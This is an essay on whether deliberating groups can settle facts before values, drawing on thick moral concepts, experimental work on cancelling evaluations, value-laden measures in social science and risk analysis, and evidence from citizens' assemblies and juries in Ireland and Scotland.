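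On this view, the vets could call the crates cruel and literally be making a purely descriptive claim, but listeners would still hear a condemnation. The question "Is this practice cruel?" would also convey a value judgment before anyone answered it. A panel member who thinks that the suffering of pigs doesn't matter morally could not comfortably say yes or no. The panel's organizer would therefore have good reason to change the question, even though the values aren't part of the word's meaning on Väyrynen's theory.

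*Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) compares several non-cognitivist answers to McDowell's argument. A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson could deny that moral words express genuine concepts. The panel's verdict on the crates would then be neither correct nor incorrect, and Stevenson thought that conflicts of interest can be resolved only by non-rational persuasion. Denying that moral words express concepts avoids McDowell's argument, but it leaves little reason to have a panel deliberate about values.

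Hare insisted that the outsider would have no difficulty. He imagined a hard-bitten person who does not value kindness but recognises the qualities that others call kind. When this person meets someone with slightly different qualities, he can predict whether the others will admire her and call her kind. Blomberg thinks Hare missed the point by assuming that "kind" already has a separate descriptive sense. Hare's example even seems to help the other side, because the hard-bitten person makes his prediction by working out what people who admire kindness would admire. He has therefore understood their outlook, which McDowell's outsider has not tried to do.

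Two later non-cognitivists, Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn, reject a different part of the argument, the claim that a genuine judgement must track some feature that natural science could recognise. If they are right, panel members could call very different practices cruel and still give one another reasons and point out one another's inconsistencies. Blomberg concludes that the argument from thick concepts is "remarkably weak" for one that philosophers invoke so often. It does seem to depend heavily on the intuition about the outsider, and people who don't share that intuition are unlikely to get it from the argument.

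### Can a speaker take the evaluation back?

Much of this debate relies on how sentences sound to philosophers. In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) tested how they sound to other people, using a standard method from linguistics called the cancellability test. A speaker can take back something she merely suggests without contradicting herself, as in "There is the door, but I am not saying you should leave". She contradicts herself if she takes back part of what her words mean, as in "Tom is a bachelor, but by that I am not saying he is unmarried".

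The researchers applied this to six negative thick terms (cowardly, cruel, manipulative, rude, selfish and vicious) and six positive ones (compassionate, courageous, friendly, generous, honest and virtuous). A typical sentence was "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." Other versions concerned her behaviour rather than her character. They recruited 868 English speakers online and excluded 89 who failed a training exercise on what a contradiction is, leaving 779 for analysis. Each participant saw only one type of sentence and rated how far the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

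| What the speaker takes back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Evaluation in a negative term, about behaviour | 7.29 |
| Evaluation in a negative term, about character | 7.21 |
| Evaluation in a positive term, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| Evaluation in a positive term, about character | 6.22 |
| Part of the literal meaning ("this is a couch", but not furniture) | 7.33 |
| A suggestion that holds in most contexts ("some" for "not all") | 3.04 |
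| A suggestion that depends on the context ("there is the door") | 2.70 |

Thick terms as a whole were rated slightly but significantly below literal meanings and far above suggestions. Neither theory's prediction was exactly right, but the results are much closer to the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. Negative terms did not differ significantly from literal meanings. "Cruel" had the highest rating of any thick term, at 8.05 for behaviour, about the same as a sentence that calls Ann a widow and then denies that her spouse died (8.14). "Honest" had the lowest, at 5.12.

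These numbers may not count against Väyrynen. The test distinguishes literal meaning from conversational suggestion, but people can convey things in other ways that are also hard to take back. "Jane has stopped smoking", for example, presupposes that she used to smoke. Willemsen and Reuter describe Väyrynen as holding the conversational view in their 2021 paper, but in an earlier one, *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020), they describe him as holding that thick terms presuppose their evaluations. Their results would count against him only if the 2021 description is right. Nor do the numbers support the strong conclusion. Even if an evaluation is part of a term's meaning, it may still be separable, as "unmarried" is from the rest of the meaning of "bachelor".

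The gap between positive and negative terms surprised the researchers, who have tested several explanations. In the 2020 paper, Willemsen and Reuter checked whether their negative words were simply stronger, but 399 participants rated the positive words as more intense. The researchers also considered whether people can more easily think of someone who is too honest than of someone who is too cruel, but the gap remained in a different task meant to discourage people from looking for such cases. An explanation based on social norms found more support. Participants agreed more strongly that a speaker who means nothing negative should not have used a negative word (6.9 out of 9) than that a speaker who means nothing positive should not have used a positive one (5.8).

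Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, later proposed that this difference between positive and negative words arises from what we expect of people. We expect others to be honest and friendly, so calling a colleague honest can mean only that he meets the minimum. We have no such minimum for cruelty. In their study, participants took a positive word as little or no praise when it described behaviour that merely met expectations, and as a good deal of praise when the behaviour exceeded them.

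In *The polarity effect of evaluative language* (2022), Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter found the same gap for the thin terms "good" and "bad", which makes the test look less reliable. "Good" is supposed to be purely evaluative, so if people find it fairly easy to take back its evaluation, the ease of taking something back can't be a very reliable sign that it lies outside a word's meaning.

The gap between positive and negative thick terms may not be general. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), which combined a cancellability task with other methods in English, Dutch and Italian, found no reliable difference between the two. It did find that thick terms behaved differently from descriptive words that were equally pleasant or unpleasant, so emotional tone alone doesn't seem to explain how thick terms behave.

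In *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, part of a blog symposium, Willemsen described a further study, then unpublished, that she had run with Judith Martens. They asked participants whether a speaker contradicts herself if she says that what Jim did was cruel but adds that she is not saying he should have acted differently. Contradiction ratings for every thick term were below the midpoint of the scale and even below those for conversational suggestions. People apparently hear "cruel" as a condemnation but not as a verdict on what someone ought to have done. If that is right, a panel could agree that the crates are cruel and still disagree about whether to ban them, since they would also have to consider the price of pork and the alternatives.

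Bianca Cepollaro, who replied to Willemsen in the same symposium, warned that each side can explain away the results that don't fit its theory. Those who think the evaluation is part of a word's meaning can say that participants stretched the words to make sense of odd sentences, while their opponents can say that the association is so routine that people struggle to drop it. She is right that the experiments do not settle the theory, but they are more useful for judging whether the chair of the panel could announce that everyone will use "cruel" in a purely descriptive sense, which is what Hare's tone of voice and Millgram's star amount to. The ratings suggest that listeners would find this use close to a contradiction. Nobody in these studies was deliberating, and a group might get used to it over several days, but I would not plan a procedure around that.

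### Mixed claims in social science

Some words in scientific reports are also thick, but their evaluative content is easier to miss than that of a word like "cruel", which sounds moral. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova, in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), calls the resulting statements mixed claims. These are empirical hypotheses about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One example is the claim that long commutes lower well-being. Researchers test it with surveys and statistics, but they first have to decide what to measure as well-being. They could ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, record how pleasant their days feel, or check whether they have friends, health and meaningful work. Each choice relies on a view about what makes a life go well for the person who lives it.

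The problem can remain even when the data are sound. Suppose that people who move to the suburbs report more satisfaction with their lives but spend more of each day irritated in traffic. One team measures well-being by life satisfaction and concludes that commuting raises it, while another measures it by daily mood and concludes that commuting lowers it. Neither has made a statistical mistake, and a larger sample wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

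Poverty measures also describe and evaluate at once. European governments commonly count a household as poor if its income is below 60% of the national median. Suppose the median is £30,000, which puts the line at £18,000, and a family has £17,500. A recession then cuts the median to £28,000 and the family's income to £17,000. The line falls to £16,800, so the family no longer counts as poor, although it has less money. If the government had kept the line at £18,000, the family would still count as poor. The income data are the same in both cases. The choice of line depends on whether poverty means lacking certain necessities or falling too far behind everyone else, and that is partly a question about what a society owes its members.

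The Global Burden of Disease study measures the harm done by each disease in years of healthy life lost. In its original version from the 1990s, a year of life in early adulthood counted for more than a year in infancy or old age, and future years counted for less than present ones. The researchers dropped both rules in the 2010 edition. The same death at age two therefore counted as a different number of lost years in the two editions. A panel that received only the totals could not tell that they included a judgment about whose years matter more.

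### Exposing the value or replacing the word

Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims, because people want to know what makes their lives better, and scientists who refused to use the concept of well-being could not tell them. She proposes that researchers state the value judgements in their measures openly, check whether they are controversial and, if they are, consult the people with a stake in the matter, including those whose lives the measure describes. For the commuting study, this would mean asking commuters, officials and other researchers whether it is reasonable to call life satisfaction well-being. On her view, a finding that has been through such a review is objective in the sense that nobody has introduced a contested value without the knowledge of the people it affects.

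The alternative is to replace the thick word with a description that everyone accepts. The commuting researchers would report only that an extra half hour of travel is associated with a certain change in answers to a question about life satisfaction. The vets would report how long the sows stay in the crates, how often they show signs of distress and how many injuries occur in group housing. The panel would then discuss whether farmers should be allowed to do this to pigs, without the experts having to say whether it was cruel.

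Replacing a word like "cruel" with a description fits the separation rule better, and it lets people with different values use the same report. But choosing what to include in the description is partly a matter of values, since "individual housing" is as accurate as "confinement in a space too small to turn round in". A description of the sows' distress may also leave out something that people meant by "cruel", such as the callousness of the person responsible. And some institutions can't replace the word. The American constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", so a court applying it can't consider only how many hours a prisoner spends alone.

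The thick word also tends to reappear when others report the research. A newspaper covering the commuting study will probably write that commuting is bad for well-being, whatever the researchers wrote, and its readers will get a claim that mixes fact and value without any review of the value judgment.

Exposure and review keep the question that people asked, but they give up some of the common ground. A person who thinks that well-being consists in achievement has little use for a finding about life satisfaction, however many commuters approved the measure. Consultation also takes time, and the result depends on whom the researchers invite. The people consulted may agree on a standard that is wrong, or they may be outvoted by others with less at stake. If the researchers hold the review after the results are known, people can favour whichever definition gives them the answer they want.

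For a single decision like the one about the crates, replacement is usually the better choice, because the panel can look at the particular facts and needs no general definition of cruelty. But officials will use a national measure of poverty or well-being for years, in decisions nobody can foresee, and they need one number that means something to the public. For such a measure, it makes sense to pay for a proper review and to publish the components alongside the total, so that anyone who rejects the official standard can recalculate the figure with their own.

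## Deciding which facts to establish

The vets' report on the sow crates can favour one side even if it contains no thick words and no mistakes, because somebody decided what the vets would measure. Figures on how often sows injure one another in group housing help the farmers who use crates, whereas figures on how confined sows behave help their opponents. A panel that received only one set could check every number and still get a misleading picture.

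The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* describes many such cases. It is a chapter of *Understanding Risk* (1996), which the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published thirteen years after its report on risk assessment and risk management. The cases involve at least five choices that someone makes before the research starts:

- The question. The US government spent billions of dollars studying the risks of burying nuclear waste permanently at one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Many people thought it should have studied temporary storage while the country debated whether permanent burial was a good idea.
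- The options. Studies in the 1970s compared coal with nuclear power as ways to generate enough electricity, but did not consider slowing the growth of demand.
- The outcomes. In 1987 two men in Brazil who were looking for scrap metal opened a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and 50 needed treatment, so a report on health alone would describe a local accident. It would leave out $20 million in cleanup costs and a 50% fall in the wholesale value of the state's farm products.
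- The groups. Pennsylvania proposed to estimate how much a new soil treatment plant would add to the health risks in Chester, a mostly poor and African American city that already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator. Community representatives replied that Chester already bore more than its share. The regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then agreed to study all of the city's pollution together, which would also allow a comparison with richer towns nearby.
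- The time span. Economists often discount future harms, so that a harm counts for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, a thousand deaths two centuries from now count for fewer than three deaths today. The waste at Yucca Mountain could harm people thousands of years from now.

Some disputes about what to study are about facts rather than values. In the early 1990s California sprayed the insecticide malathion to get rid of the Mediterranean fruit fly, and most of the research concerned the health of residents who might be exposed to the spray. Critics said that the flies were already breeding in the state, so spraying could not eradicate them and biological pest control deserved study instead. An entomologist might answer the factual question of whether the flies had settled in California. In Chester, by contrast, the two sides could have agreed on all the facts and still wanted different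 studies.

### Two accurate reports on the same mines

The National Academies borrow an example from Crouch and Wilson, who compared two measures of danger in American coal mines. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, but deaths per employee rose slightly. Both could happen because each miner was producing much more coal.

Suppose a panel has to decide whether mines need stricter safety rules, and two organisations prepare evidence packs on how well the existing rules have worked. The figures below are invented but follow the real pattern.

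| | At the start | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| Coal produced (million tons) | 500 | 600 |
| Accidental deaths in the year | 600 | 240 |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.5 | 1.6 |

According to the mine owners' pack, deaths per ton have fallen by two thirds. A panel that read only this pack would probably keep the existing rules. According to the union's pack, a miner's yearly risk of dying in an accident is slightly higher than it was twenty years ago, and a panel that read only that would probably want stricter rules. Both packs are accurate, and both organisations may have acted honestly. Crouch and Wilson thought that deaths per ton was the better measure for a nation that needs a certain amount of coal, but that a labour leader might reasonably care more about deaths per worker.

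One remedy is to give the panel both packs, which takes little work here because anyone who has the first three rows can calculate the other two. But both packs count only accidental deaths, so they leave out a miner who dies of lung disease ten years after he retires. A plain count also gives the same weight to a motorcyclist who dies in a crash and the pedestrian he kills, though only the motorcyclist chose to ride. Counting lost years of life instead gives more weight to the deaths of young people. The National Academies point out that treating all deaths as equal is also a judgment.

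### The case for starting with values

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, thinks that people usually make decisions backwards, starting with the alternatives and only later asking how to judge them. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in the *MIT Sloan Management Review*, he argues for "values first". His example is air pollution standards, which people have usually compared by the parts per million of each pollutant. Analysts who asked the people affected what they cared about would hear about health, visibility and jobs, and could then find out how each standard would affect these.

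*Improving Your Decision-Making*, a set of slides on the method, divides it into five steps. A person states the decision she faces, lists her values as objectives, creates alternatives that would serve them, describes how well each alternative would achieve each objective, and weighs the pros and cons. The first three steps turn a vague problem into a list of objectives and a list of alternatives. These lists determine what to estimate in the fourth step, where experts on the facts have most to contribute.

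Decision theory supports Keeney on one point. A finding is useful for a decision only if it could change what someone should choose, which depends partly on that person's values. Anna and Ben both thought there was a 10% chance of the bad outcome at the nuclear plant, but they disagreed about building it because Ben minded cancers more. Suppose a study could show whether the chance is really 5% or 15%. Anna's total would be 35.5 at 5% and 26.5 at 15%, so she would build the plant either way and the study is worth nothing to her. Ben's total would be 6.5 at 5% and −20.5 at 15%, so he would build only at 5%. If the two results are equally likely, the study raises his expected total from 0, which he gets by not building, to 0.5 × 6.5 = 3.25. Judging whether the study is worth its cost therefore requires knowing how much Anna and Ben mind a cancer.

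People are bad at listing what they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school again and write down every objective that mattered to them. They then gave the students a master list of 28 possible objectives and asked them to tick the relevant ones. The 62 students who completed the task correctly had written down an average of 7.4 objectives but ticked 13.6. More than half of the objectives they ticked matched nothing they had written. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked as most important, and 10% had left out the one they ranked first.

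Ticking boxes is easy, and a list can introduce new concerns as well as remind people of old ones, so the gap probably exaggerates how much the students forgot. Still, they had all recently made this decision themselves. A citizens' panel on nuclear waste would be in a worse position. If it listed its values only once, at the start, and sent the list to the experts, they would probably leave out something the panel cared about. Keeney himself accepts that going back and forth between values and alternatives is useful.

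### Stakeholders, experts and citizens

Renn, Webler and colleagues (1993), in *Public Participation in Decision Making*, describe a procedure that puts values both before and after the facts. Peter Dienel, one of the co-authors, developed the original version in Germany in the early 1970s. It has three steps:

1. Stakeholders supply the criteria. Researchers interview organised groups with an interest in the decision and arrange each group's answers in a "value tree", with general values at the top and specific criteria at the bottom. They then combine the trees. No group can delete another group's criterion, but it can give that criterion a weight of zero. The output is a joint tree that all the groups have approved.
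2. Experts supply the estimates. The researchers turn the criteria into measurable indicators, which the stakeholders check. Experts with different views then rate every option on every indicator in small groups, and the groups whose ratings are furthest from the median have to defend them. The output is a profile of each option, with the range of defensible estimates and the reasons for any dissent.
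3. Citizens supply the evaluation. Panels of about 25 people, chosen at random, receive the tree and the profiles and question witnesses over several days. They can add criteria but can't remove any. The output is a recommendation to the officials who will decide.

The procedure excludes the interest groups from the ratings and the final weighing because Renn and colleagues expect each group to rationalise the option it already prefers. A group can still exaggerate its concerns at the first step, but this does less damage because an unnecessary criterion requires only some extra research.

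The largest trial began in 1982, when the West German research ministry wanted to know which energy policy informed citizens would prefer. Thirteen stakeholder groups produced 141 criteria, about 30 experts estimated how each policy would perform on them, and 24 panels in seven communities evaluated the results. The panels unanimously rejected the policy with a high energy supply and favoured conservation, while accepting nuclear power as necessary for a time. But a parliamentary commission had drawn up the four policies in 1979, before anyone asked the stakeholder groups about their values, so those values shaped what the experts measured but not the initial choice of options. Keeney would have wanted the values to be established before the options, though the panels could at least suggest changes to the policies.

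A smaller trial in New Jersey shows how experts can misjudge the public's concerns. Rutgers University wanted to spread sewage sludge on a research farm, and the nine experts who assessed the risks were convinced that residents worried about smells, traffic and groundwater. But the residents cared most about the long-term effects of pollutants on farmland and about their farming community coming to look like a "waste dump". They also cared a great deal about fairness. The experts could have produced excellent figures on traffic without changing anyone's view of the project.

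The New Jersey researchers had replaced the full first step with a literature review and some interviews because local groups showed little interest. The citizens, led by landowners next to the farm, soon dismissed the facilitators, held their own meetings and rejected the sludge. Rutgers then withdrew its proposal. The citizens were partly revolting against a procedure that others had designed for them. Renn, Webler and Johnson describe a similar mismatch across hazardous technologies in *Public Participation in Hazard Management*. Professionals judge a risk mainly by expected losses per unit of time, while the public cares more about long-term effects, unfair siting and lack of personal control.

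The weakest point in the procedure is probably the move from criteria to indicators. If residents say they want to remain a farming community, a researcher might measure the number of working farms, the price of land, or what people in the next county think of the place. Each indicator could rank the options differently. Requiring stakeholders to approve the indicators is a safeguard, but many interests, including those of people not yet born, have no organised group to represent them.

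### Alternating between questions and findings

*Understanding Risk* proposes a looser arrangement. Its opening chapter, the National Academies' *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, distinguishes analysis, in which experts use rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions, from deliberation, in which people discuss, reflect and persuade. Deliberation frames the analysis, which then informs further deliberation. The chapter also distinguishes getting the science right from "getting the right science", which means studying the issues that matter most to the decision. According to the chapter, the government relied too heavily on one subset of the science at Yucca Mountain because it presumed that everyone knew which question needed an answer.

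A later chapter, the National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, explains what each side contributes at each step. In outline:

| Step | Input from analysis | Input from deliberation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Signs of a hazard and what might reduce it | Other ways to see the problem | One or more definitions |
| Designing the process | Who is exposed, and whom the law requires officials to include | Who should represent whom | A list of participants and a plan for research |
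| Choosing options and outcomes | The rough size of each effect | Overlooked harms and reasons to exclude an option | A shortlist to study |
| Gathering information | Measurements and models | New questions, local knowledge and interpretations | Findings |
| Synthesis | Statistical summaries and estimates of uncertainty | Whether the summary answers people's questions | An account of the risks and of what remains in dispute |

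An EPA-sponsored negotiation over drinking water in 1992 and 1993 shows how the alternation works. Chlorine kills dangerous microbes in water, but it also reacts with natural organic matter to form by-products that can cause cancer. The EPA had defined the problem as a trade-off between these two risks. Some negotiators disagreed because they thought water suppliers could avoid the trade-off by removing the organic matter before adding chlorine. The committee asked its technical advisers, who brought in 23 experts. The new data indicated that protecting the land around reservoirs would help but would not be enough. The negotiators never agreed on one definition of the problem, but they agreed on criteria for an acceptable solution, including health, fairness and cost. They eventually proposed both limits on the by-products and measures to prevent them, which nobody had expected at the start.

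Settling all the facts before the aims, or all the aims before the facts, would have worked badly here. If the facts had come first, the experts would have studied only the EPA's trade-off. If the aims had come first, the negotiators might have committed to an insufficient form of prevention.

When California began ranking its environmental risks, it also sharply separated the technical committees from those dealing with social and economic questions. The two groups would meet only near the end. Participants objected that the technical committees might overlook how unequally the risks fell on different people. The state's environmental agency redesigned the process, and the technical committees began to study this inequality. The project also started a public debate about whether fairness belongs in risk analysis at all, and the governor distanced himself from the project's findings.

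The approach is expensive, and the National Academies recommend its most extensive forms for only a few decisions. They also admit that many of their examples had not been carefully evaluated, and that nobody had used the three-step procedure often enough for them to recommend it with confidence. Although the cases are good evidence that alternation can bring up questions experts would have missed, they only weakly support the claim that it improved the final decisions. It is hard to see how one would measure that improvement without first agreeing on the values.

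### Climate assemblies and their remit

Perlaviciute (2024), in *Citizen assemblies should involve citizens as experts on their own values*, argues that citizens' assemblies on climate focus on facts and so underuse what citizens know best, which is what matters to them and why. She calls the current model "rationalistic and primarily fact orientated". Its designers assume that people will make good decisions if experts inform them, although expert information can itself be biased or influenced by society's values. Her examples include the UK's climate assembly and a Dutch citizens' assembly on energy. The UK assembly had to say how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, with the target date already set.

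Perlaviciute wants to change every stage: selecting members, setting the remit, guiding the discussion, writing the recommendations and building them into policy. An assembly on home heating, for instance, might recruit people with different values as well as different ages and incomes. Before the first lecture, the facilitators might ask members what they want from a heating system and what they would hate to lose. Experts could then explain how each policy would affect those things, and each recommendation could include a list of the values it serves.

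This is a proposal, not the report of a trial. One worry is that values stated before any evidence tend to be too general to help. Nearly everyone wants heating to be affordable, fair and clean, and members may not discover that they disagree until they learn that the cheapest option is not the cleanest. That justifies asking about values again after the evidence, but not skipping the question beforehand.

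Organisers of assemblies can reply that a clear remit and a balanced advisory group already deal with the problem. *Generative learning*, part of a set of standards from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, calls for balanced, accurate and comprehensive evidence from witnesses with a range of views. An advisory group checks the plans and materials, sometimes with the help of an impartial expert. Involve answers the charge that those in power rig the agenda by saying that the advisers come from all sides of the debate, that organisers put all the evidence online, and that members can ask for more. A fixed remit also helps because a government is more likely to use advice on a question it asked.

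These safeguards protect well against a slanted answer to the question in the remit, but much less well against a slanted question. An advisory group drawn from all sides of a debate will reflect the sides that already exist. In the 1970s, a group with equal numbers of coal and nuclear experts would have looked balanced, but it might never have mentioned slower growth in demand. CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), from a British research centre on climate and social change, found that an assembly's scope and the policy options it receives strongly affect what it recommends. According to CAST, no method simply reflects what citizens wanted all along. Designs that start from ready-made options tend to produce proposals that governments can use, but they leave citizens less room for their own ideas.

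Involve's standards also say that members should select at least some of the evidence or witnesses they hear. This addresses the problem more directly, because members can look for facts the organisers did not think of. It works best if members choose after hearing enough evidence to notice gaps, but while there is still time to find another witness. The MBA students recognised many of their objectives only when they saw a list, and a panel asked on its first morning which witnesses it wants faces much the same difficulty. Showing members the concerns other groups have raised, as Renn and colleagues do with the value tree, would probably help more than asking whether they have any questions.

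Outsiders can help too. In *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion*, Jen Roberts and her co-authors want organisers to disclose how they chose their experts, so that others can see who is missing. TU Delft's *Paper published in Sustainability on the first Participatory Value Evaluation* (2022) describes a proposal by Anatol Itten and Niek Mouter to combine small climate assemblies with mass participation, partly because the assemblies can favour expert opinion and lose touch with the wider public.

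### Whether the answers become value-laden

Facts can be neutral even when values decided which facts people looked for. The union may have counted deaths per thousand miners because it cares about miners, but a mine owner who repeats the calculation will also get 1.6. *The Idea of Risk Characterization* makes a similar distinction. A good analysis of drunk driving can be objective in the sense that any competent scientist would reach the same results, yet it draws attention to drivers and away from the design of cars and roads. If nearly all the research is about drivers, the public will get a biased understanding of why people die in crashes, even if each analysis is sound.

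Letting values decide which questions to ask normally makes the answers incomplete rather than value-laden. But incomplete evidence can turn into a value judgment when someone summarises it. For example, they might replace the measure "deaths per ton fell" with the verdict "the mines became safer", which mixes fact and value.

The other way is harder to notice. In an expected utility calculation, an unlisted outcome adds nothing to any option's total, as if it were worth zero. The National Academies give the example of cleaning up a contaminated site near people's homes. The work can destroy gardens and force residents to leave temporarily, and some older residents oppose it for that reason. If analysts leave out the disruption and recommend the option with the best total, they have treated the gardens as worthless, though nobody involved may believe they are. A list of known omissions alongside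 the total would at least let the residents see what was left out.

The requirement to settle facts before values therefore holds only in a weaker form. A group can settle a particular factual question before deciding what to do, but it can't settle every fact first. There are too many, and the group needs some idea of what matters to choose among them. A sensible order is to collect concerns from people who are likely to disagree, gather evidence on those concerns, ask what is missing, and leave enough time and money to look for it.

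## Running a separate phase for the facts

Once a group knows which facts it wants, somebody has to present them. Citizens' assemblies and the smaller citizens' juries, which researchers call mini-publics, normally set aside time for this before the members decide what to recommend. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, compared three Scottish juries with nine other mini-publics on energy and the environment. The programmes varied, but a typical one runs roughly like this:

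1. Organisers give the members briefing papers, videos or other background material.
2. Witnesses speak for 15 or 20 minutes each. Five witnesses was both the smallest number and the most common.
3. The members question the witnesses, usually for longer than the talks lasted.
4. The witnesses leave, because organisers worry that members will talk less freely in front of them, and the members discuss the issue with the help of facilitators.
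5. The members draft recommendations and vote on them.

Roberts and colleagues contrast this with the philosopher Thomas Christiano's proposal that citizens choose the aims of policy and experts work out the means and their consequences. The democratic theorist John Parkinson objects that citizens rightly care about means too. Two people who both want clean electricity may disagree about putting turbines on a hill above their town, and their dispute can be about values even though the turbines are only a means.

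### Ireland's assembly on abortion

Ireland used a programme of this kind for a moral question. Its Citizens' Assembly had 99 members, chosen at random to reflect the population, and a judge, Mary Laffoy, as chair. They spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 on the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's and so ruled out almost all abortions. The parts of the programme can be sorted roughly by the kind of claim they dealt with:

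| Part of the programme | What the members heard or did | Kind of session |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The amendment's history, what it permitted, and the law in other countries | Factual |
| Medicine | Risks in pregnancy, and how doctors diagnose fetal abnormalities | Factual |
| Ethics | Ethicists with different views on the moral status of the fetus | Ethical |
| Personal accounts | Recordings of six women whom the amendment had affected | Mixed |
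| Advocacy | Talks by 17 organisations, including churches and campaign groups | Mixed |
| Table discussions | Private conversations with a facilitator throughout the programme | Mixed |
| Ballots | Votes on the amendment and on acceptable grounds for abortion | Ethical |

A lawyer who explains that the constitution gave the fetus an equal right to life is stating a fact about Irish law. A member could accept it without believing that the fetus has such a right. The recordings are harder to classify, because a woman who describes what the law did to her is giving evidence about its effects, but hardly anyone would hear her account only as information.

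The factual sessions were split up, with table discussions after each set of presentations. Members could therefore start discussing values on the first weekend, but they had to wait until the end to make the decision.

The ballots then asked about values in terms that the medical evidence could inform. Members voted separately on fetal abnormalities likely to cause death before or shortly after birth and on significant abnormalities unlikely to do so. Doctors could say, with some uncertainty, which conditions belonged in each category. Of the members who voted, 89% would allow abortion if the baby was likely to die and 80% if it was not. Members also had to judge how large a risk to the woman's physical health should be enough, which doctors could not decide for them. For a serious risk, 93% would allow abortion, but only 79% would for a risk that the ballot did not call serious.

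Of the members, 87% voted against keeping the amendment unchanged. 64% thought abortion should be lawful for any reason, and most of them wanted a time limit. In a referendum in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the amendment. But the members had not voted on these questions before hearing the evidence, so the results can't show how far the sessions changed their minds, or whether the medical talks had more effect than the moral arguments.

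### Three juries on wind farms

A Scottish research project measured these changes directly. *Involving communities in deliberation* (Roberts and Escobar, 2015) reports on three citizens' juries that met between November 2013 and February 2014 to answer the same question, "What should be the key principles for deciding about wind farm development, and why?" Coldstream (15 jurors) had no wind farm nearby and none planned, Helensburgh (14) had a proposed one, and Aberfeldy (18) had existing ones. The organisers did not reveal the topic when recruiting the 47 jurors, which made it harder for people with strong views to volunteer.

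Each jury met on two Saturdays, two to three weeks apart. The first was for information. One witness, who was supposed to be impartial, introduced energy and climate change. A witness for wind power then faced one against it, and another pair debated wind farms. The jurors took home an information pack and later received written answers to their remaining questions. On the second Saturday, without witnesses, the jurors set their own agenda and worked out their principles. Two organisers acted as information officers, who could look up what was in the pack or what a witness had said.

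The jurors filled in questionnaires at the start and end of each day. They learned about climate change and energy on the first Saturday and in the weeks before the second, when many did their own reading. They were more likely to recall correctly what they had learned from that reading. On the second Saturday they learned nothing measurable about these topics, and some passed on incorrect information, but they explored trade-offs more than before.

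This is the best evidence in the project for a separate factual phase. If the organisers had relied on discussion alone to establish the facts, the jurors would probably have learned less and spread more mistakes. But the evidence also suggests that a group needs access to reliable information after the witnesses have left, since new factual claims keep coming up when people argue about what to do.

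The jurors' opinions also changed most on the information day, some towards wind farms and some against. But four of the five witnesses at each jury were there to argue for a side, so this doesn't show that facts change minds more than discussion does. One opponent of wind farms described the money that developers give to local communities as bribery. The payments are a matter of fact, but "bribery" is a thick term that also condemns them. Nobody can tell from the questionnaires whether a juror who turned against wind farms that day had learned about the payments or had accepted the condemnation.

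The mix of people on a jury affected how it handled the evidence. Recruitment problems left one jury with few members who initially favoured wind farms. Its members scrutinised the two sides' witnesses unevenly, raised few counter-arguments and ended up more strongly opposed. The two more diverse juries moved from a largely positive view of wind energy's impact to a moderately positive one. All three had the same phase for facts, so a separate phase evidently doesn't guarantee that a group will examine them even-handedly, and the group also needs members who want to challenge each side's claims.

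All the juries agreed on a set of principles, and 84% of the jurors said that these reflected their views to a large extent. But the juries had only about eight hours for discussion over the two days, and none of them had time to write down the reasons for its principles, though the question had asked for them. Without the reasons, readers can't separate the factual premises from the value premises. A principle such as limiting wind farms in a certain area might rest on a belief about tourism, or on the conviction that some landscapes should be left alone whatever the consequences. A planner who reads only the principle can't tell whether better data on tourism would make any difference.

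### Witnesses who had to inform and persuade

Roberts and colleagues interviewed all seven people who had served as witnesses. The organisers had asked the introductory witness to explain the context "rather as a teacher might" and the others to give "evidence, stories and arguments" for their own positions. At least three of the seven nevertheless thought their job was to educate the jurors, and four doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time. One felt he had to "dumb down" his material.

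The witnesses also distrusted one another's evidence, especially that of their opponents, while each thought his own was sound. The three who spoke for wind power worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body, and the other witnesses suspected them of repeating the industry's line. Some witnesses thought that the academics could say what they liked because nobody would hold them to account. Jurors and other witnesses also questioned the neutrality of the supposedly neutral witness, and one witness complained that there was nobody to cross-examine him.

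All seven disliked the format of one speaker for and one against. Most thought the subject had more than two sides, and three said a debate was a poor way to learn. But a debate guarantees that somebody has a reason to point out the weaknesses in a claim, which the critic of the neutral witness thought was missing. Roberts and colleagues suggest questioning several witnesses together as a panel, which would keep the challenge but make it easier to see why the witnesses disagree.

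*Experts and evidence in public decision making*, a guide for organisers by Roberts and Lightbody (2017), concludes that "factual evidence and emotional argument cannot be separated". The interviews show only that these witnesses did not separate the two, after the organisers had asked most of them for evidence, stories and arguments in the same short talk. An organiser could instead ask for two talks, one on the effects of wind farms and one on whether those effects are acceptable. Some values would still get into the first talk, but the jurors would know when a witness was supposed to be arguing for a conclusion.

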